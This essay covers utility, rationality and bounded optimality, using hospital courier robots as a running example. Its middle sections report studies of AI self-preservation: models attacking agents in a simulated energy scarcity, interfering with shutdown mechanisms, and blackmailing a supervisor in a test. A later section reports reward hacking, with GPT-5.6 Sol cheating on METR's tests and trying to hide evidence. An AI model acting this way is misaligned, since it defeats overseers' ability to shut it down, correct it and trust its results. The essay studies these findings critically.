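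This result weakens the claim that GPT-4o has deeply ingrained biases about whose lives matter but doesn't refute it. GPT-4o may have learned that "No preference" is the proper answer and still favour some countries when that answer isn't available. If it were indifferent, its forced choices should have balanced out. This would matter if a hospital used such a model to rank patients without allowing ties.

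### Tests on newer models

Two studies from June 2026 tested whether fitted utilities predict anything beyond the choices they came from. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The utilities again fitted well, predicting 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome was sometimes one the model ranked highly, such as saving lives in a country it favoured, and sometimes one it ranked low.

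Three other language models judged pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcomes. Leaving out ties, they gave these results:

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

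The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from a preferred outcome. The other rows rule out some simple explanations. The models could produce better work, the judges could recognise it, and the models took account of the promised outcome, since they wrote worse when it was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that a model will work towards what it chooses. However, their experiment measured only writing quality. They cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

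The other study, *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), tested the coherence of the choices themselves. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and produced three worse and three better versions of each. For an outcome that lets citizens criticise the government in print, a worse version might allow only private criticism, and a better one might also protect critics from reprisals. The researchers compared all seven versions of 100 outcomes with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

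Ten models in 16 configurations passed 59.5% of these comparisons on average. They ranged from Llama 3.1 8B (2024) to Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which had the highest score, 80.1%, when it reasoned before answering. The results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 (2026) show no steady rise with scale:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
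| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't help every model. It lowered the score of GLM-4.5, a 2025 model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The models could identify the better version, choosing it 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions directly. But the test is very strict, because a model fails a comparison if it chooses a better version even one time fewer in 20 trials than a worse one. On average, a curve that moves steadily in one direction accounts for about 93% of the variation in the models' choices, so most of the failures were probably small reversals. These reversals matter more for fine comparisons, such as exchange rates between lives, than for a broad ranking of good and bad outcomes.

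### A simulated struggle for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, August 2025) describes a simulated world in which language-model agents could run out of energy and die. Agents spent energy on every step and gained 50 units by reaching an energy source. They could also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt contained no instruction to survive, but it suggested a struggle for survival. It included a warning that agents would die without energy, and it listed each agent's age in "steps survived", its descendants and who had attacked it.

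In the scarcity test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source anywhere. The researchers repeated the test with one extra sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route either was safe or led through poison, and the prompt included a warning that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent.

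| Model and listed version | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, April 2025 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, April 2025 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
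| Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, May 2025 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials each percentage represents, but it was almost certainly six. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. Claude Sonnet 4 shared energy an average of 0.333 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is what six trials would give if the agent shared twice in one trial and never in the others.

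GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when told it was a game. If being told this made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time, by a standard test for small samples. Zero attacks in six trials is also weak evidence that a model won't attack, because a model that attacks in 30% of trials has a 12% chance of never attacking in six.

Masumori and Ikegami claim that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test. Their text also contradicts their table, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking when told that this was a game. According to the text, it refrained only when not told this.

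Combining the models strengthens the treasure results. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku together obeyed in 18 out of 18 trials on the safe route and 6 out of 18 on the poisoned one, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. It's less clear that the agents valued their lives above the task. The three models that always obeyed moved about 6.7 squares north on the poisoned route, compared with 13 to 14 on the safe one. If the treasure was equally far away on both routes, these agents usually died before they reached it. An agent that turned back would then have given up nothing, because the task was impossible.

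### Experiments on shutdown

For *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models to test whether they accept being switched off before they finish a task. Several models from 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. How often this happened varied widely between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their rules, than when it was in the user's message.

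*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, attributes shutdown resistance to unclear instructions. The team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in the same kind of test and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority.

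*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that resistance also disappeared when the team told models they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. This result is harder to reconcile with a survival instinct, because an agent that placed a high utility on its own survival would have had more reason to resist after learning this.

Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4. He therefore thinks the results give little support to the fear that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. He also describes a 2025 test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails and blackmailed a supervisor who planned to shut it down, so the evidence extends beyond models with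 exercises left to finish. Unclear instructions explain much of the resistance, but they are also common in ordinary use, and a model that interferes with its off switch whenever nobody has mentioned the switch is still unsafe.

### A survival utility, a sub-goal or imitation

If survival has a utility of its own for these models, their behaviour should depend mainly on whether they will survive, and less on how the prompt describes the situation. GPT-4o's behaviour changed after one added sentence, but this is only weak evidence against the idea because there were so few trials. Masumori and Ikegami instead suggest that GPT-4o attacked out of a genuine survival instinct, because it mostly stopped when it was told that the situation was a game. This assumes that GPT-4o had taken a prompt about grid squares and energy units for a real threat. It's also unclear what was supposed to survive,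 since GPT-4o itself keeps running when its character in the simulation dies.

Zhou and Ackerman's results don't settle whether trained language models value their own survival, because the outcomes they offered the models concerned only religions, animals, countries and policies.

The shutdown experiments fit better with survival as a sub-goal of finishing the task. If the instructions also require a model to accept shutdown, staying on no longer serves its goal. This is compatible with Google DeepMind's explanation, because unclear instructions leave finishing the task as the main goal. Schlatter and colleagues attribute the resistance to incomplete tasks in their title, so the two teams may disagree less about its cause than about how worrying the resistance is. The sub-goal explanation fits the scarcity test less well, because the agents in that test had no task that required them to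 stay alive.

Imitation of human writing seems the best explanation for the attacks in that test. People have written many stories and games in which starving characters fight over food, and Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models absorb survival reasoning from such text. Its weakness as an explanation is that it fits almost any result, because people also write about characters who share their last meal, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in five of its six trials.

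A better test would keep the simulation's rules but remove the language of life and death, for example by calling energy "credits" and death "leaving the board". An agent that values staying in the simulation should behave as before, whereas an imitator might not. Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack" and saw similar behaviour, but their prompt still told agents that they could die.

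All of these experiments can be explained without a survival utility, although they don't rule one out. The models tested for self-preservation date from 2024 and 2025. It matters to a hospital that installs a language model in its courier robot whether the model values survival itself or only as a means of finishing its task. Clear instructions can remove a sub-goal that comes from the task, but they may not remove a utility for survival. Staff could test for such a utility by switching the robot off when it has nothing left to deliver, since the sub-goal alone would then give it no reason to resist.

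## What "best behaviour" means

Suppose a hospital wants to buy the courier robot that behaves best. "Best" has no definite meaning until the hospital decides whose utility counts, whose beliefs supply the probabilities, whether to judge the robot before or after learning the outcome, and which other programs to compare it with. Changing any of these choices can change which of two robots is better.

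### A measure outside the agent

A *performance measure* is the utility function that someone outside an agent uses to judge its behaviour. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) defines it as a function U that gives a number to every history of the environment's states. U defines the problem that the designer has to solve, and belongs to neither the agent nor the environment. The agent's software doesn't have to contain U. For example, a courier that follows a fixed list of rules can score well on U without storing any utilities.

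An *agent function* f specifies the action that follows each possible sequence of observations, but not how the agent arrives at it. In an environment E without chance events, f produces exactly one history, and the agent's value there is the utility of that history:

V(f, E) = U(the history that f produces in E).

A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face takes an average, weighted by the probability p(E) of each one:

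V(f) = Σ p(E) × V(f, E).

These probabilities are the designer's. In classical decision theory, an agent maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs, which may differ from the designer's. A robot that wrongly believes the south lift is broken can therefore make the best choice by its own beliefs and still score badly.

### Two couriers and three judges

Suppose the hospital compares two programs over a night of 20 deliveries. "Direct" always leaves at once, and "Careful" recharges first if the battery is low. The results depend on whether the lifts work:

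| Program and night | On time | Late | Never arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, lifts working | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct, one lift broken | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Careful, lifts working | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Careful, one lift broken | 12 | 8 | 0 |

The hospital, a patient and the maker all give 1 to a punctual delivery and 0 to one that never arrives. They disagree about late deliveries, as they did about the insulin. If the two kinds of night are equally likely, the expected totals are:

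| Judge | Utility of a late delivery | Direct | Careful | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.85 | 18.7 | 19.2 | Careful |
| Patient | 0.60 | 18.2 | 17.8 | Direct |
| Maker | 0.95 | 18.9 | 19.7 | Careful |

The ranking of the two programs reverses when a late delivery is worth about 0.71. Each program is the same in every row, so "the better program" has no meaning until we specify whose utility we are using. A single ranking for all three people would require deciding how much weight to give each person's utility.

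Beliefs can also reverse the ranking. By the hospital's measure, Careful is better only if the chance of a broken lift is above about 24%. A maintenance engineer who puts the chance at 50% should choose Careful, while a night nurse with the same utilities who puts it at 10% should choose Direct. By her estimate, Direct scores 19.7 and Careful scores 19.5.

Suppose the hospital accepts the engineer's 50% and installs Careful, and every lift works that night. Careful scores 19.55 and Direct would have scored 20, so the hospital picked the worse program in hindsight, even though it was the better choice given what the hospital knew beforehand. Russell and Subramanian note that perfect rationality doesn't require omniscience, so it is fair to judge a single decision by what was known when it was made. Results still matter, because a long run of nights with working lifts would show that 50% was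 a bad estimate. The heart-allocation study judged policies in hindsight when it compared each one with perfect foresight. That comparison is useful for measuring the room for improvement, but a real policy can't be expected to match perfect foresight.

A program that behaved like Direct when the lifts worked and like Careful when one was broken would score 19.4 by the hospital's measure and beat both. It belongs in the comparison only if the robot can find out about the lifts in time. If the robot's computer needs until morning to analyse the maintenance records, it cannot run a program that behaves this way.

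### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian define a *perfectly rational* agent as one whose agent function has the highest value of all possible agent functions, including those that no computer could carry out. In any nontrivial environment, choosing the best action takes time, and the environment keeps changing in the meantime. A chess program could in principle find the right move by searching every line of play to the end. Russell and Subramanian call this *calculative rationality*, and remark that such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Under tournament rules, it would lose on time.

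In another approach, the agent chooses the best calculation as well as the best action, so that it thinks only as long as thinking is worthwhile. Russell and Subramanian call this *metalevel rationality*. But deciding which calculations are worthwhile is itself a calculation, often a harder one than the original decision.

They therefore move the comparison from actions to programs. Let M be a machine, and let V(l, M) be the value of the behaviour that results when M runs program l. A *bounded-optimal* program is

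l\* = the program l that M can run with the highest V(l, M).

The machine can always meet this standard, because every candidate is a program that it can run. The time a program spends calculating affects its score through the history that results, just like everything else the program does.

Their main example is a machine that sorts post. It reads the address on a letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, or the machinery jams. The time between letters varies. To show how to value a program under an uncertain deadline, they consider three routines that each recommend an action:

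| Routine | Running time | Expected reward of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds. When it arrives, the machine acts on the best answer it has. If a program runs the three routines in order, there is a 20% chance that the deadline falls before any routine finishes, a 50% chance that only the quick answer is ready and a 30% chance that the medium one is ready too. The slow routine would finish after 14 seconds, which is always too late. The program's value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slow routine gives the best answers, but a program that runs only that routine has a 30% chance of finishing, so its value is lower, at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

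On a machine twice as fast, the ranking reverses. Running only the slow routine then takes 3.5 seconds and scores 0.455, while running all three in order scores 0.435. So which program is better depends on the computer. The same dependence appeared in the optimal reward problem, where a limited agent can score higher by pursuing something other than its designer's utility.

The best program is easier to find when the machine knows the deadline. It is then the single best routine that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the reward by a fixed amount, the best program is the routine with the highest reward after that reduction.

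A bounded-optimal program can still be a bad one. If a courier robot's processor is too slow to recognise people in its path, the best program for it may be one that keeps it in the dock. Bounded optimality doesn't establish whether a robot's best program is good enough to let it into the corridors, so the hospital has to judge that separately.

### Whether any behaviour maximises some utility function

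Some people object that maximising utility is an empty standard because every behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function could equal 1 if it does what it in fact does in each situation.

The same construction works for any policy π. Let the utility of a whole history h, including the agent's actions, be

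U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π would take at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets 1 for certain, and no policy can get more. The function has to score the whole history at once. Suppose it instead gave one point for each step that matched π, and π drove the robot down a staircase at step 10 of a 100-step shift. Following π would score 10 points before the robot was destroyed, while stopping once at the top of the stairs and following π for the rest of the shift would score 99.

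The claim is true because nothing restricts which number each history gets. But a function built this way predicts nothing, because an observer must already know what the agent would do in every situation to write it down. If the agent then does something unexpected, the observer can build another function that fits just as well.

The claim that an agent maximises utility becomes testable when we restrict what utility can depend on. The traveller in the earlier example pays to fly to Paris and back, so she ends up where she started with less money. If her utility depends only on where she ends up and how much money she has left, and more money is always better, then staying home would have been better. Her trip would therefore show that she doesn't maximise a utility function of this kind, unless she had false beliefs about the flights or their cost.

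Another useful restriction is that the function must be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. "It wants punctual deliveries" is short, but it predicts what a courier will do in a building it has never entered. The function built from π fails this restriction because it is at least as long as a description of π. Researchers who fit utilities to language models apply a similar test when they check whether the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting.

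The objection doesn't affect performance measures, because someone chooses U before the agent acts. Most programs fail to maximise the hospital's U, and the hospital can measure how far they fall short. The objection does affect arguments that a very capable agent must pursue goals in the world, with the dangers of self-preservation, simply because it obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The twitching creature can obey them too. A better argument is that engineers who train agents and score them by their results will discard those that waste charge going round in circles, so the agents they keep probably act as though results matter. This is an empirical claim about how people build machines.

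### Measures that reward the wrong behaviour

A well-known textbook example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose performance measure is the amount of dirt it collects. Suppose a room contains 10 grams of dirt. One cleaner collects all 10 grams and stops. A second empties its bag onto the carpet and starts again, so after 50 rounds it has collected 500 grams. By this measure, the second cleaner's behaviour is 50 times better. But the owner wanted a clean floor, and a measure that gave one point for each hour the floor stayed clean would rank the first cleaner higher.

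The cleverer vacuum cleaner maximises its function very well, but someone chose that function carelessly. As with a chess program rewarded for taking pieces, the remedy is to measure the result that people want. This is harder when the result is a piece of software and another program checks it.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

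METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored those runs:

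| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest for the same model and the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put Sol far above both, though the Claude models' figures might also rise under that rule.

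Counting cheating as success measures how well Sol gets past the checking program, much as grams collected measured the vacuum cleaner. Counting it as failure measures how often Sol does the work within the rules, but may underestimate what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been informative, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results, supplied by OpenAI, and from the long-term trend that Sol's abilities in software and research weren't far beyond those of other leading models.

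METR's usual rule comes closest to what an employer would want, since a hospital that asks for a working delivery schedule doesn't want one that only fools the checker. But the rule scores cheating the same as an honest failure. An employer might consider cheating much worse, especially since OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A score with only two values can't express that difference, just as a two-valued utility can't rank one failed delivery below another. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so its results may partly reflect how clearly the instructions stated the rules.

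### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon questioned whether agents should look for the best option. People and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate, so he studied agents that *satisfice*, meaning that they stop searching once they find an option that meets a preset *aspiration level*. A courier with an aspiration level of 0.8 that finds a route worth 0.7 keeps looking. If the next route is worth 0.84, it takes that one without finding another worth 0.95.

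Satisficing can itself be the best policy once searching has a price. Suppose each new route is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, and examining it costs 0.02. With an aspiration level of a, the courier examines 1/(1 − a) routes on average and ends up with one worth (1 + a)/2 on average. Its expected net utility is

(1 + a)/2 − 0.02/(1 − a).

| Aspiration level | Average number of routes examined | Expected net utility |
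|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.710 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.800 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.575 |

The best aspiration level is 0.8. A courier that holds out for a route worth at least 0.95 does worse than one that settles for 0.50, because it searches too much. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that people can calculate the best level for certain problems, but object that this adjusts one number and leaves the rest of the agent's design fixed. A program that remembers good routes or asks a nurse might beat every satisficer of this kind.

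The philosopher John Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, makes the more radical argument that outside small artificial problems there is usually no best plan to find. He first argues that agents have to choose plans rather than single actions, because actions interfere with each other, and choosing the best option for each one separately can produce a bad combination. For example, a delivery robot with a low battery may do best to recharge before delivering a package. But if it chooses a charging station across town, where it also has other work, it may do better to deliver the package first.

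Pollock shows that almost no plan passes a test of rationality that seems natural, namely that no competing plan has a higher expected value. Suppose an office robot has to take a document to one of two offices, and delivering it to the first is worth 10 while delivering it to the second is worth 8. If recharging is worth 5, the competing plan "go to the second office, then recharge" is worth 13 and beats just going to the first. But "go to the first office, then recharge" is worth 15 and beats that plan. Someone can then add another useful errand to the losing plan, and so on. Every plan that covers only part of the robot's life loses to some longer competitor, so by this test it is never rational to adopt one.

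A plan for the robot's entire existence would have no room for additions. Pollock calls such a plan a *universal plan* and argues that real agents can't construct one. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to prepare for 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, situations. He doesn't believe that general rules, which can cover many situations at once, could make the task manageable for an agent such as a rover on an unexplored planet.

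He proposes that an agent should instead keep a *master plan*, which combines everything it has decided to do but hasn't yet done. It should make a change C to the master plan M whenever

EV(M after the change) > EV(M).

The agent acts on the best plan it has so far and keeps improving it for as long as it runs. Pollock distinguishes this from satisficing. A satisficer rejects any plan below its threshold and stays with the first acceptable one, while Pollock's agent accepts any plan, however modest, that improves on what it has, and replaces that plan as soon as it finds a better one.

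Bounded optimality can be used to answer Pollock, although Russell and Subramanian published it before he wrote. His argument applies to plans, which anyone can extend. Bounded optimality compares programs that run the robot for its whole working life, and adding "and then recharge" to one of them just produces another program already on the list of possible programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million, so it can hold at most 2 to the power of 67 million or so different programs. Because the list is finite, at least one program on it has the highest expected score. A program also doesn't have to spell out an action for each of 10⁹⁰ situations, because it can work out what to do as each situation arises.

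This reply shows that "best" can have a definite meaning, but not that anyone can find the best program. Russell and Subramanian admit they can't yet identify the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer, and they prove their results for much simpler machines. Pollock's point that real agents can't search every possibility therefore applies to designers as well. The reply also depends on a performance measure and a probability for each environment. Designers of a planetary rover may have no sensible way to assign probabilities to terrain nobody has seen.

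The two approaches can work together, because an agent uses Pollock's rule to plan and a designer uses bounded optimality to compare agents. Two robots that follow his rule can perform very differently if one considers promising changes first and the other spends time on useless ones. Pollock allows that a mail-delivery robot, with its narrow range of tasks, might manage with ordinary optimal planning. A hospital courier is similar. Its engineers can't check every program that fits in its memory, but they can test the few they have written on a year of recorded nights and install the one that scores highest by the hospital's measure.
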